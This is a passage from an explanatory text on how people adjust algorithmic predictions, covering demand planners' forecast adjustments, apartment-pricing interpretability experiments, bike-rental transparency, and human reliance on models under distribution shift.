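The size of an adjustment may therefore be a rough sign of how sure the planner was that the case was exceptional. But the researchers had no separate measure of how reliable the planner's information was, and used the size of the adjustment as a proxy. Planners were right more often when they made large changes, but the records can't confirm that better information was the reason. The records also can't rule out constant weighting, because the companies did not record planners' initial predictions.

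Fildes and colleagues tested a ban on small adjustments by cancelling the smaller half of the adjustments in a set of later forecasts reserved for testing. For forecasts that the manufacturers had raised, the median error fell slightly, from 21.7 to 20.0 per cent, but the mean error rose from 42.5 to 45.1 per cent. For those they had lowered, the mean error rose from 29.8 to 36.0 per cent, because the ban also cancelled useful small reductions. The time small adjustments take may be a stronger argument against them than their effect on accuracy. The drug company's 17 review meetings a month used about 80 hours of its managers' time.

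### Raising and lowering forecasts

Lowering a forecast worked well at both the manufacturers and the retailer. Raising one had more mixed effects. At the manufacturers, it reduced the median error from 20.2 to 17.6 per cent but increased the mean error from 29.1 to 39.6 per cent, because a few of the adjustments made the forecasts far less accurate.

The manufacturers' planners were often right that sales would be higher than the software predicted, but they overestimated by how much. The forecasts they raised were typically about 10 per cent too low before the adjustment and about 9 per cent too high afterwards. The adjustments were roughly twice as large as they should have been, and at about that size an adjustment in the right direction no longer improves the forecast.

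Planners also misjudged the direction more often when they raised forecasts than when they lowered them. At the manufacturers, 34 per cent of upward adjustments and 28 per cent of downward ones were in the wrong direction. At the retailer, the figures were 51 and 21 per cent. Fildes and colleagues found that when the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast in the month after a mistake of this kind, they were wrong again 43 per cent of the time. They should seldom have been wrong again if they had the right event in mind and had only expected its effect too early. The researchers attribute the pattern mainly to optimism, which Fildes and Goodwin think planners may share with colleagues in sales and marketing.

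The contrast looks larger in percentage errors than it would in units. If a planner forecasts 200 units and 100 are sold, the error is 100 per cent, but if she forecasts 100 and 200 are sold, it is 50 per cent, although she misses by 100 units both times. Percentage errors therefore penalise forecasts that are too high more heavily, and these are the usual result of raising a forecast too far. But the share of adjustments in the wrong direction does not depend on the error measure, and Fildes and colleagues report that other measures of accuracy showed the same pattern.

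Fildes and Goodwin also calculate the effect of banning upward adjustments. They report that the manufacturers' planners reduced the mean error by 3.6 percentage points with their adjustments, and that with a ban the improvement would have been over 20 points. These two figures do not seem to cover the same forecasts. In the working paper's data, the improvement is 3.6 points across all 7,405 forecasts that the planners changed, and about 20 points across the 3,392 that they lowered. If the ban had returned the raised forecasts to the software's predictions, the improvement across all 7,405 would have been about 9 points. That is still a large gain, but the ban would also have removed the upward adjustments that helped.

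A milder rule is to halve every adjustment. In the later data, this reduced the mean error of the forecasts that planners had raised, from 42.5 to 38.1 per cent at the manufacturers and from 47.7 to 38.5 per cent at the retailer. But it increased the mean error of the forecasts they had lowered, from 29.8 to 49.3 per cent at the manufacturers and from 23.6 to 27.8 per cent at the retailer. Planners had already lowered many of these by too little, so halving the adjustments made the forecasts less accurate.

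Goodwin and Fildes's participants ignored the statistical forecast when they allowed for a promotion, whereas Fildes and colleagues conclude from a regression that the companies' planners gave it too much weight. The regression is weak evidence of this because it had no constant term, so a general tendency to forecast too high could produce a similar result.

### What planners were trying to achieve

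When the retailer's planners raised forecasts, the new figures had a mean error of 65 per cent, about double the software's 32 per cent. Fildes and Goodwin found that the planners were often deciding how much stock to hold rather than predicting the most likely sales. If the software forecast 500 units, they might enter 550 because that much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. They called the new figure a forecast, but its error is weak evidence of whether they could recognise an exceptional week.

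The drug company also preferred to forecast too high. Company records alone don't show whether a planner overestimated a promotion's effect or knew its likely effect but was afraid of running out of stock.

Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, gave 313 people, more than 85 per cent of them experienced forecasters, a service-level target, which is the required chance of not running out of stock. Such a target should affect how much a company orders but not how much it expects to sell. Earlier experiments had found that it influences forecasts even when people are told to predict the most likely demand and are paid for accuracy. Fahimnia and colleagues found that a high target was especially likely to make people forecast too high during promotions. Planners may therefore overestimate sales in exceptional periods partly because they worry about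 empty shelves.

Another problem is that a planner may change a forecast because the software is poor, even if nothing unusual is happening. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate than the software, both for the forecasts that planners changed and for those they left alone. Fildes and colleagues could seldom check why a planner had made a change. The systems at three of the companies had a place for notes, but planners filled it in so erratically that they could not later explain their adjustments from the notes.

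Unchanged forecasts are hard to interpret too. The retailer's four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week, so they can't have considered most of them individually. When they left a forecast unchanged, they may have judged the week to be ordinary, or they may never have looked at the forecast.

### Later evidence on promotions

Later studies differ on whether people adjust too much or too little for promotions. According to Fahimnia and colleagues, Trapero and colleagues (2013) found that managers at a manufacturing company often adjusted too much. De Baets and Harvey (2020) found that people forecast too low during promotions and too high in normal periods. We would expect this second pattern if people did not separate the two kinds of period enough and let each affect their forecasts for the other. Optimism and the fear of running out of stock could lead managers to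 adjust too much, though the two studies differed in many other ways.

Planners also need to know whether the software already accounts for the promotion. If its forecast of 160 jars includes the effect of a half-price offer, a planner who adds 60 more has counted the offer twice. Fahimnia and colleagues describe a study by Sroginis and colleagues (2023) in which forecasters working with models that included promotions often misinterpreted the information and adjusted too much. Once the model predicts a promotion's effect well, the promotion is no longer an exceptional case, even if the planner still sees it as one.

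Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal (2019), in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, examined whether extra information about an event distracts forecasters from the average effect of past promotions. They found that such information can reduce accuracy when its value is unclear. For example, a planner might hear that the sales team is excited about the next offer and pay too little attention to the last ten offers, which each added about 60 jars.

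Lancaster University's *New research insights on how to best Forecast for Promotions* (2012) describes an automatic model of promotions that was substantially more accurate than both a simple baseline forecast and the experts, though the experts still added value under some conditions. Better software can therefore take over many of the cases that planners used to handle, leaving them with events that are harder to identify or new to the company.

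The broadest recent evidence is less favourable to planners than the results from the manufacturers. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of products, although the results varied between datasets. Lowering a forecast usually helped, especially when the cut was large, while raising one was more likely to reduce accuracy. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed instead to respond to cues that were irrelevant or predicted little.

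### Forecasts from machine learning

Most of this evidence comes from fairly simple statistical forecasts, but planners also adjust predictions from machine-learning systems. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied such adjustments using 30 million daily forecasts for individual products in individual shops. The data came from a large European retailer and an AI provider, and included weather and holidays. In *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, an account of the study from KLU, where she did her doctorate, Khosrowabadi says the key is to help planners decide when they need to intervene and when they can leave the system alone.

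*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) has a language model revise a statistical forecast and requires it to support its changes with evidence. This resembles Goodwin's requirement that people record a reason, but it does not establish which forecasts a company's human planners should change.

*Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023), a field experiment in retail, found that human intervention improved machine-learning forecasts most when the forecasts looked far ahead and uncertainty was low. Intervention was least likely to help when the forecasts were for the near future and uncertainty was high. The four-company data similarly suggest that adjustments work better for products with steadier sales. Erratic sales make it harder for a planner to tell a special event from an ordinary fluctuation, even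 though they may seem like a reason to step in. Planners may therefore help least when a company asks them to concentrate on its most unpredictable products.

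## Price estimates for unusual apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people who can see how a model works notice more easily when it is about to go wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online predicted the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a simple formula. Most of the apartments were typical, but a few had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the formula priced these much too high.

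### A formula that overvalues bathrooms

The simpler version of the formula used only two features of an apartment:

predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model works well for most apartments and accounts for 82 per cent of the variation in sale prices. But it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the apartment's size. It predicts $816,000 for a 726-square-foot apartment with one bathroom and $1,516,000 for one of the same size with three, although the extra bathrooms leave less room for everything else.

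The table shows two of the typical apartments and all three of the unusual ones.

| | Bedrooms | Bathrooms | Square feet | Formula's prediction | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 2 | 2 | 1,240 | $1,680,000 | $1,700,000 |
| Typical | 3 | 2 | 1,530 | $1,970,000 | $2,530,000 |
| Two-bathroom | 1 | 2 | 750 | $1,190,000 | $649,000 |
| Three-bathroom | 1 | 3 | 726 | $1,516,000 | none |
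| Tiny three-bathroom | 1 | 3 | 350 | $1,140,000 | none |

The last two apartments have no sale price because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made them up. The researchers explain that they could not find a real apartment for which both versions of the formula made the same large mistake.

The formula's error in dollars was slightly larger for the second typical apartment than for the two-bathroom one. But nothing obvious in the typical apartment's description suggests an error, whereas anyone who thinks about a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms can guess that the formula will overprice it.

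The other version of the formula used eight features, including the number of bedrooms, and it also overpriced the unusual apartments. The algorithm in the demand experiment went wrong because it left out a feature that participants could see. The eight-feature formula included every fact that participants had about each apartment, but they also knew that few buyers want a third bathroom in so small a space, and that knowledge still counts as private information.

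### Visible and hidden formulas

In the first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues divided 1,250 participants into five groups of about 250. Two groups saw the formula's workings beside each apartment, such as the $350,000 per bathroom. Two others saw its prediction and which features it used, but not how it combined them. In each pair, one group had the two-feature version and the other the eight-feature version. The fifth group had no formula. Everyone saw all eight features of every apartment. For the typical apartments, the four groups with a formula also saw the same predictions, so only the presentation differed among them.

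Participants practised on ten typical apartments and learned each one's sale price. They then predicted the prices of twelve more without feedback, starting with ten typical ones in random order and ending with the two-bathroom and the three-bathroom apartment. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own final prediction. The researchers measured correction by the size of the adjustment, ignoring its direction. When the model badly overprices an apartment, a large adjustment suggests that the participant has noticed the problem.

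On the three-bathroom apartment, participants who could see the model's formula adjusted its prediction less than those who could not, and so made worse predictions themselves. The researchers had expected that seeing the formula would help people catch the model's mistakes. Seeing it did help participants guess what the model would predict, at least in the two-feature version.

The difference was small. The paper's statistics imply that it averaged about $37,000, on an apartment that the model priced at $1.5 million. All four groups with a model predicted higher prices for the two unusual apartments than the group without one did. Hiding the formula therefore reduced the model's influence on people's predictions but did not remove it.

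The other three experiments help show when the gap appears. The table gives the gap in standard deviations, calculated from the reported tests, so that the experiments can be compared.

| Experiment | People with a model | What changed | How much less people corrected the three-bathroom apartment when the formula was visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 998 | | 0.19 |
| 2 | 598 | Prices cut to a tenth | 0.34 |
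| 3 | 802 | Participants predicted every price before hearing of the model | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Participants did not guess the model's prediction | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | 0.00 (not significant) |

The second experiment used prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, in case New York prices had confused people, and the gap was if anything larger. Seeing the formula did not significantly change how far people adjusted the price of the two-bathroom apartment in either of the first two experiments, perhaps because a second bathroom is not unusual enough. But in the second experiment, people who saw the formula made larger errors on that apartment.

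### Information overload and other explanations

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible formula gave people too many numbers to take in, so they overlooked the odd layout. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their own price estimate. Those who saw the two-feature formula could guess the prediction accurately, so their guess for the three-bathroom apartment was very high. Those who did not see the formula guessed too low, apparently because they assumed the model would adjust for the odd layout, and this lower number may have helped them.

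The third experiment fits both explanations. Participants predicted the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard of the model, and later saw their initial predictions again next to the model's. In this experiment, seeing the formula no longer reduced how much they corrected its mistakes. They may have noticed the extra bathrooms because they had looked at the apartment before the formula could distract them. Or they may have stayed close to their own, more sensible prediction.

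In the fourth experiment, participants made no initial prediction and no guess about the model, so neither could anchor their final estimates. Everyone used the two-feature version of the model, with its workings either visible or hidden, and judged both three-bathroom apartments with a typical one in between. Half of them saw a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account.

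Without the message, people again corrected the model less when they could see its formula, so anchoring on a guess can't be the whole explanation. With the message, people corrected the model more, and the gap between those who saw the formula and those who didn't disappeared for the larger apartment. For the tiny apartment, the gap fell from about 0.35 standard deviations to about 0.17. The remaining gap is not statistically significant, but it is too large to conclude from this experiment that the message removed the problem.

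The researchers did not measure overload directly, and the evidence that it explains the gap is mixed. People who saw all the workings of the eight-feature formula made the least accurate predictions in the first two experiments, which fits the overload explanation, although the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data. But the fourth experiment produced the gap with a formula that contains only three numbers, which is not much to take in. If people were overloaded, the eight-feature formula should also have made them much worse at correcting the estimates for unusual apartments, but the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features on this.

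Another possibility is that people found the formula persuasive. Someone who sees only a price of $1.5 million may wonder where it came from, but seeing that three bathrooms at $350,000 each make up most of it gives them a reason to believe it, even if a bad one. Before the first experiment, the researchers had similarly noted that people might follow a model more closely if they understood how it reached its predictions. The red message does not help distinguish between the two explanations, because it could help both people who had overlooked the third bathroom and people who had noticed it and accepted the formula's price for it.

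The message appeared only on apartments that the model badly overpriced, so anyone who took it as a hint to change the prediction would have been right every time. The researchers suggest that a second model could detect unusual cases and warn people about them. But it would also flag some unusual apartments that the first model prices correctly, and people who adjusted those predictions would become less accurate. An experiment would need to include some apartments of that kind to test whether a warning helps people judge a case or merely prompts them to change the number.

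### Adjustments to typical and unusual apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested for differences between groups' predictions for the same kind of apartment. Testing whether people treat ordinary and unusual apartments alike requires comparing the same people's predictions for both kinds.

On typical apartments, participants with a model predicted better than those without one but worse than the model itself, so they would have done better to adopt its predictions unchanged. The two-bathroom apartment was the only unusual one with a real price. In the second experiment, participants with a model predicted that price better than the model did but worse than people who had never seen the model. By this rough comparison, participants departed from the model too much when it was about right and too little when it was badly wrong, much as participants did in the demand experiment by Balakrishnan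 and colleagues.

In the first experiment, seeing the formula made both problems worse. The reported tests imply that people who saw it made larger adjustments to typical apartments and smaller ones to the three-bathroom apartment. The difference between those two adjustments was at least $37,000 smaller among people who could see the formula than among those who could not. The second experiment showed the same pattern, though the result for typical apartments was not quite significant. In the third, people who saw the formula made slightly smaller adjustments to typical apartments, so the formula's effect on those adjustments may depend on whether people first make a prediction of their own.

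These results don't show whether people used constant weighting. People may have made larger adjustments only because they disagreed more with the model, as the cinema manager did on the evening of the street closure. Participants in the first, second and fourth experiments made no initial predictions, so those experiments can't distinguish greater disagreement from a change in trust.

The data from the third experiment could be used to calculate separate weights for typical and unusual apartments. But the researchers used the weights to compare the groups' general reliance on the model, and they judged how well people corrected the estimates for unusual apartments by the size of the adjustment. They have put their data and code in a public repository, so someone else could calculate the separate weights.

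The unusual apartments were also few and very similar. Each participant saw two, and the four experiments used only three in total. All three had one bedroom and an unusually large number of bathrooms, and the model priced them all too high. A participant who thought the model's prices were always too high would therefore have seemed to recognise the unusual apartments, and nobody knows how the same people would have treated an unusual apartment that the model priced too low. The surprising result about visible formulas depends mostly on the two invented apartments. These never sold, so there is no correct price for judging how large the adjustment should have been.

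The design is more realistic in one respect, though, than that of the demand experiment, where exceptional products were common. In the first two apartment experiments, participants judged 20 typical apartments before the first unusual one. They still lowered their estimates for the two-bathroom apartment far enough below the model's prediction to be more accurate than the model, but they would have been even more accurate without seeing that prediction.

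### Bike rentals and limited adjustments

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that also varied whether people could see how a model worked. The 280 participants predicted how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. The model used the weather, the time and the type of day, and its average error was about 80 bikes. Before they began, half the participants saw graphs of how each feature affected the model's predictions.

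The researchers also varied how much people could change the model's predictions. Before making any of their 20 predictions, one group had to choose between using the model's numbers unchanged and working without the model. A second group made the same choice but could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes if they used it. A third group saw every model prediction and could change it as much as they liked.

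| | Chose the model | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| No changes allowed | 51% | 128 bikes |
| Changes of up to 50 bikes | 74% | 110 bikes |
| Any change allowed | no choice to make | 100 bikes |

Letting people make small changes therefore made them more willing to use the model, as Dietvorst and colleagues had found in a similar study in 2018. The graphs made no statistically significant difference to how often people chose the model or to how accurate their estimates were. Of the participants who had a choice, 64 per cent of those who saw the graphs chose the model, compared with 60 per cent of those who did not. Across all three groups, the average error was 109 bikes with the graphs and 116 without.

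These results don't contradict the apartment experiments, because Bohlen and colleagues did not test unusual cases. They did not single out hours that the model would get badly wrong, and they averaged each person's errors over all 20 predictions. They also did not collect initial predictions, so the weight people gave the model is unknown. The graphs might have made people better or worse at catching a large mistake without changing these averages much.

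Most changes that people made to the model's predictions increased the error. Still, 68 of the 280 participants were more accurate than the model, and all but one of them had access to its predictions. Some people can evidently improve on them, but the averages don't show whether they did so with many small corrections or a few large ones.

The 50-bike limit keeps people from making a good prediction much worse, but in an exceptional case it would also keep them from fully correcting a very bad one. If the model predicted 500 rentals for an hour when a marathon had closed most of the streets, a participant who correctly expected 100 could go no lower than 450.

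## Cases unlike the data the model was trained on

The apartment formula failed on obviously odd layouts. A model can also fail on people who look normal, because its developers had no data on anyone like them.

### Distribution shift

Suppose a statistician builds a model from records of defendants aged 25 and over to predict who will break the conditions of pretrial release. A court then uses the model for defendants of every age. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases people use it on. Defendants under 25 are out-of-distribution cases for this model, and those 25 and over are in-distribution.

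Among older defendants, a clean record is good evidence of low risk, because a man of 45 has had 27 years of adult life in which he could have been arrested. A man of 19 has had only one. A model trained only on older men may give both clean records the same weight, and so predict too low a risk for the younger man. Statisticians call this kind of change *covariate shift*, because the mix of defendants has changed but the link between age, record and risk has not.

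The usual test of a model can miss this problem. Developers normally set aside a random part of their data and test the model on it, but in this example the defendants in that part would also all be 25 or over. MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes research in which the most accurate models in one setting were wrong about a large share of cases in another.

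### Young defendants and short biographies

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, deliberately included cases unlike the model's training data. They expected people to notice more of the model's mistakes on these cases and so improve on its predictions more.

The study used three tasks. In the release task, participants predicted whether a defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date before trial. In the reoffending task, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In both tasks, they saw seven facts about each defendant, including age, race and criminal record. In the profession task, they read an online biography and decided whether its subject was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

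Liu and colleagues trained a simple linear model for each task. They trained the release model only on defendants aged 25 and over, the reoffending model only on those aged 26 and over, and the profession model only on biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were therefore out of distribution.

Each task had 1,296 participants, all online workers, in six groups of 216. Everyone judged ten cases like the model's training data and ten unlike it. One group had no help from the model. Two groups saw its predictions and the reasons for them during a short practice round, but not while they judged the 20 cases. The other three groups saw them throughout. Some groups could also change the facts of a case and see how the prediction changed, but this did not make them significantly more accurate than people who saw fixed explanations.

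The table compares the model with the group that had no help.

| Task | Cases | People alone | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | in-distribution | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| Release | out-of-distribution | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | in-distribution | 60.0% | 65.5% |
| Reoffending | out-of-distribution | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | in-distribution | 63.5% | 84.1% |
| Profession | out-of-distribution | 68.4% | 76.6% |

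Guessing would be right half the time in the two defendant tasks, so the release model was barely better than guessing for younger defendants. These drops are larger than a typical shift would cause, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that lowered the models' accuracy the most.

All six groups were less accurate than the model in every task on cases similar to its training data. The gap was usually smaller on cases unlike that data. Among these, people still did significantly worse than the model on short biographies. Some groups did slightly better than the model on younger defendants, but never by a statistically significant margin.

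The gap between people's accuracy and the model's would have narrowed even if people had treated every case in the same way. In a yes-or-no task, overriding a wrong prediction makes it right, and overriding a right one makes it wrong. Suppose someone overrides one release prediction in five, at random. The model is right for 68.4 per cent of older defendants, so her accuracy on them falls 7.4 points below the model's. It is right for only 55 per cent of younger defendants, so her accuracy on them falls just 2 points below. Liu and colleagues make this general point, and they checked whether behaviour had changed by looking at how often people agreed with the model.

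### Agreement with the model

The next table shows how agreement differed between out-of-distribution and in-distribution cases, with the number of groups in which the difference was statistically significant.

| Task | All predictions | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | lower in 6 of 6 groups | lower in 5 of 6 | lower in 6 of 6 |
| Reoffending | lower in 4 of 6 | no significant difference | lower in 3 of 6 |
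| Profession | higher in 1 of 6 | higher in 5 of 6 | different in 1 of 6 |

In the defendant tasks, people agreed with the model about 10 points less often when the defendants were younger. Liu and colleagues think this suggests people recognised that the model was more likely to be wrong about younger defendants. In the profession task, agreement was higher for cases unlike the training data, but by less than 4 points.

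The conclusion about younger defendants is doubtful, because agreement with the model also fell among participants who could not see its predictions. In the release task, it fell even in the group that had never encountered the model. In the reoffending task, it fell significantly in all three groups that judged the cases without the predictions, but in only one of the three that saw them. Distrust cannot explain the fall among participants who did not see the predictions, so much of the overall fall must have come from people's own judgements matching the predictions less often.

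Accuracy rates alone explain part of the difference in how often people and the release model agreed about older and younger defendants. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 54 per cent of older defendants and 51 per cent of younger ones. The actual difference was larger, perhaps because they used similar clues for older defendants and different ones for younger defendants.

A better test of reliance is how much agreement rises when people can see the predictions, and whether it rises more for one kind of case. In the reoffending task, the fall in agreement was no longer significant in two of the three groups that saw the predictions. Seeing them may have raised agreement more for younger defendants than for older ones, which would mean that people relied on the model more where it was worse. But this evidence is weak, because Liu and colleagues tested each group separately,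 and a significant result in one group may not differ significantly from a non-significant result in another.

For the profession task, Liu and colleagues suggest that people turned to the model when they had little text because they were less confident, and that a longer biography made them confident enough to overrule it even when it was right. The 15 students they interviewed in a pilot study were indeed more confident about professions than about defendants. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) similarly found that online fact-checkers responded too little to an AI's predictions largely because they overestimated the precision of their own information.

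However, without the model's help, participants did better on short biographies, identifying 68.4 per cent of the professions, compared with 63.5 per cent for longer ones. Their answers also matched more of the model's correct answers on short biographies. Part of the reversal therefore came from people getting more of the short biographies right. Participants may still have felt less sure about the short biographies, but the pilot interviews did not compare them with long ones.

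Participants also had little chance of noticing the shift. A 22-year-old defendant does not look unusual the way a tiny apartment with three bathrooms does, and the interface did not mark cases that differed from the training data. People tend to judge an AI by the features of a task that matter to humans, according to *Human Learning about AI* (2024), and few would think of 281 characters as a boundary. Participants had reason to suspect the model only if its prediction or its reasons looked wrong.

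Someone may also distrust a prediction for the wrong reason. Some students in the pilot study rejected predictions because the model treated a violent offence as a sign that a defendant would keep to the terms of release. That was a real pattern in the data, perhaps because people facing serious charges have more to lose.

The participants were also online workers, not judges. Online workers have seldom assessed defendants of any age, so younger defendants were new to the model but about as familiar to the participants as older ones. An experienced judge may have seen hundreds of 20-year-olds and could add much more to the predictions of a model trained on none. Few experiments test people with that kind of experience. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, found that 20 of 22 studies used lay people or online workers.

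### Yes-or-no answers and numerical weights

Agreement would be a weak measure of adjustment even if every participant had seen the predictions. Suppose a model puts a defendant's risk of reoffending at 80 per cent, and people must answer "yes" if they think the risk is above 50 per cent. After seeing the prediction, Dana raises an estimate of 30 per cent to 45, and Eve raises one of 40 per cent to 52. Both have moved three-tenths of the way to the model's prediction, giving it a weight of 0.3. But Dana's answer is still "no" and Eve's is now "yes", so a researcher who records only the answers will conclude that Dana ignored the model and Eve followed it.

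People sometimes agree with a prediction they would have made anyway. To exclude such agreement, some researchers ask for an answer before showing the prediction and look only at the cases where the two differ. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the *switch rate*, the share of these cases in which the person changes to the AI's answer. It counts switching to a wrong answer as over-reliance and failing to switch to a right one as under-reliance.

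People's final agreement with a model can be lower for out-of-distribution cases than for in-distribution ones even when they are equally willing to switch to its prediction. Suppose they initially agree with the model on 80 per cent of in-distribution cases and 60 per cent of out-of-distribution ones, then switch in a quarter of the remaining cases of each kind. Their final agreement is 85 per cent for in-distribution cases and 70 per cent for out-of-distribution ones. Liu and colleagues did not collect initial answers, so nobody can calculate switch rates from their experiment.

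The switch rate is an imperfect measure of how much weight people give the model, because it also depends on how sure they were at the start. People who are unsure start close to 50 per cent, where a small movement is enough to change their answer. If unfamiliar cases make people less sure, they will switch more often even if they give the model the same weight.

Collins points out in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that when people see the prediction first and answer only once, disagreement with the AI is the only visible sign of adjustment. If a person agrees with the AI, researchers can't tell whether they considered the case and moved some way from the AI's answer or simply deferred to it.

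### Greater reliance on a worse model

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied how people rely on a model under covariate shift. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* that people in that study relied on the model more for out-of-distribution cases, where it performed worse. This result conflicts with what Liu and colleagues concluded from the defendant tasks.

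Whether this is a mistake depends on how well people would have done without the model. Under the formula for the best weight, a person with a typical error of 20 should give a weight of 0.8 to a model with a typical error of 10. If an unfamiliar kind of case doubles the model's error to 20 and the person's error stays at 20, the best weight falls to 0.5. But if her error rises to 60, the best weight rises to 0.9. She should then rely on the model more than before, even though its error has doubled, because her own has tripled.

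In the release task, by contrast, the model's accuracy was 13 points lower for younger defendants, while unaided people's accuracy was only 5 points lower. People therefore had good reason to rely on the model less for younger defendants.

The two studies may also differ in what people knew about the shift. Liu and colleagues describe Chiang and Yin's work as studying people who are aware of the shift, whereas their own participants saw no label marking the affected cases. Someone who learns that a case is unlike the training data has a reason to distrust the model. If the case also looks strange to her, she has a reason to distrust her own judgment too, so she might rely on the model either more or less.

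Some later evidence suggests that surprise makes people defer. Di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026) ran three experiments, summarised in IESEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* When events matched their expectations, people tended to dismiss an AI's contradictory suggestion and assume the AI was malfunctioning. When something unexpected happened, they stopped trying to solve the problem themselves and tried to make sense of the suggestion. If they couldn't, they often blamed their own understanding and accepted it. They were even more likely to do this when the suggestion was clearly wrong or absurd, which is harder to defend than deferring for lack of expertise.

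One explanation could reconcile much of the evidence: people may overrule a model when a case feels familiar, often when the model is right, and defer to it when a case feels strange, sometimes when it has no relevant data. People would then have no strong tendency to defer in the defendant tasks, because the younger defendants did not look strange. But no experiment described here separately varied how unfamiliar a case was to the model and to the person, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

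*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports that when people get little feedback on a model's performance, their reliance on it depends on how often it agrees with them in cases where they feel confident. A doctor might trust a model on a rare illness because it agrees with her about common ones, although its developers may have had thousands of records of the common illnesses and none of the rare one.

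People can also carry too much distrust from one set of cases to another. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, asked 234 participants to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from a small language model. Some first practised finding errors in the model's advice and explanations on eight reviews, only four of which it had judged correctly. In the main task, its advice was right 80 per cent of the time. Those who practised underestimated the model and relied on it less, though the researchers had hoped they would become more selective. The experiment did not include out-of-distribution reviews, but the practice round was similarly unrepresentative because the model was less accurate in it than in the main task.

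Even a statistician with good records might not know how much weight a model deserves on a new kind of case. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) used past forecasts to find the best way of combining a human prediction with a model's:

combined prediction = constant + b × human prediction + c × model's prediction

The study estimated the constant, b and c from questions on some topics and then applied them to a topic it had left out. It found that the relationship between human and model predictions can change with the topic in ways that are hard to anticipate. A person who has learned how far to trust a model on one topic may need to relearn this for another topic.

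### Numerical adjustments to outliers

In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues asked people to adjust numerical predictions, which avoided the problems of yes-or-no answers. The team includes all three researchers from the demand experiment with features A and B, and first presented the work in about 2024. They compared *inliers*, cases that resemble the training data, with *outliers*, which do not. An algorithm trained on inliers may make large errors on outliers, so people should usually adjust its predictions more for outliers.

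Participants who saw both inliers and outliers did not vary their adjustments enough between the two. Their final predictions were 143 to 176 per cent further from the best possible ones than those of participants who saw only one kind. That is about 2.4 to 2.8 times as far, on average. The increase looks so large partly because the researchers measured distance from the best possible prediction. Measuring distance from actual outcomes would have added unpredictable random variation to both groups' errors and made the percentage smaller.

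This result resembles that of the demand experiment, except that people there gave the algorithm too similar a weight across kinds of product, while here they made adjustments that were too similar in size. Giving the algorithm the same weight every time can produce both results, as when the cinema manager corrected the forecast too little on the evening of the street closure. But changing every prediction by the same amount would also make the adjustments too similar, so this finding alone doesn't show which habit people have.

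The second experiment tested whether people would do better if they knew which kind of case they were looking at. A warning that some of the case's features were outliers reduced the distance from the best prediction by an average of 35 per cent, an endorsement that the features were inliers reduced it by 28 per cent, and using both messages reduced it by 49 per cent. People can therefore vary their adjustments more when they are told which kind of case they have, which suggests that part of the difficulty is noticing the shift or knowing that it matters. This is unlikely to be the whole difficulty, because if the combined messages had helped the mixed group in the first experiment by as much, its predictions would still have been roughly 24 to 41 per cent further from the best ones than those of people who saw only one kind of case.

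A sharp line between inliers and outliers is artificial, as Liu and colleagues say of their own cut-offs. A 24-year-old defendant differs little from a 25-year-old, and a model trained only on people aged 25 and over may predict the younger defendant's behaviour well. In a third experiment, DiSorbo and colleagues included cases with features just outside the range of the training data, and report that the warnings and endorsements still worked. Cases far outside the range can also turn out to be ordinary, and a warning based only on the range would flag those too.

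People may be able to find the cases a model handles well even when nobody sorts the cases for them. Lai and colleagues asked 240 online workers to act as moderators of an internet forum, with a model that predicted which comments were toxic. The workers searched the comments, looked at the model's predictions, and chose keywords. The model could then flag only comments that contained at least one of those keywords.

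Some workers had a model trained on comments from the same community, and others had one trained on different data. With both models, the workers' keywords raised the share of flagged comments that were toxic. Combining the keywords with the model worked better than the model alone in both cases, but it beat a simple rule that flagged every comment containing a chosen keyword only when the model was trained on the community's own comments. Workers with the model trained on different data had found places where it was more reliable, but they would have done better to ignore its predictions and use their keywords alone.

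## Radiologists who combine their own reading with an AI's

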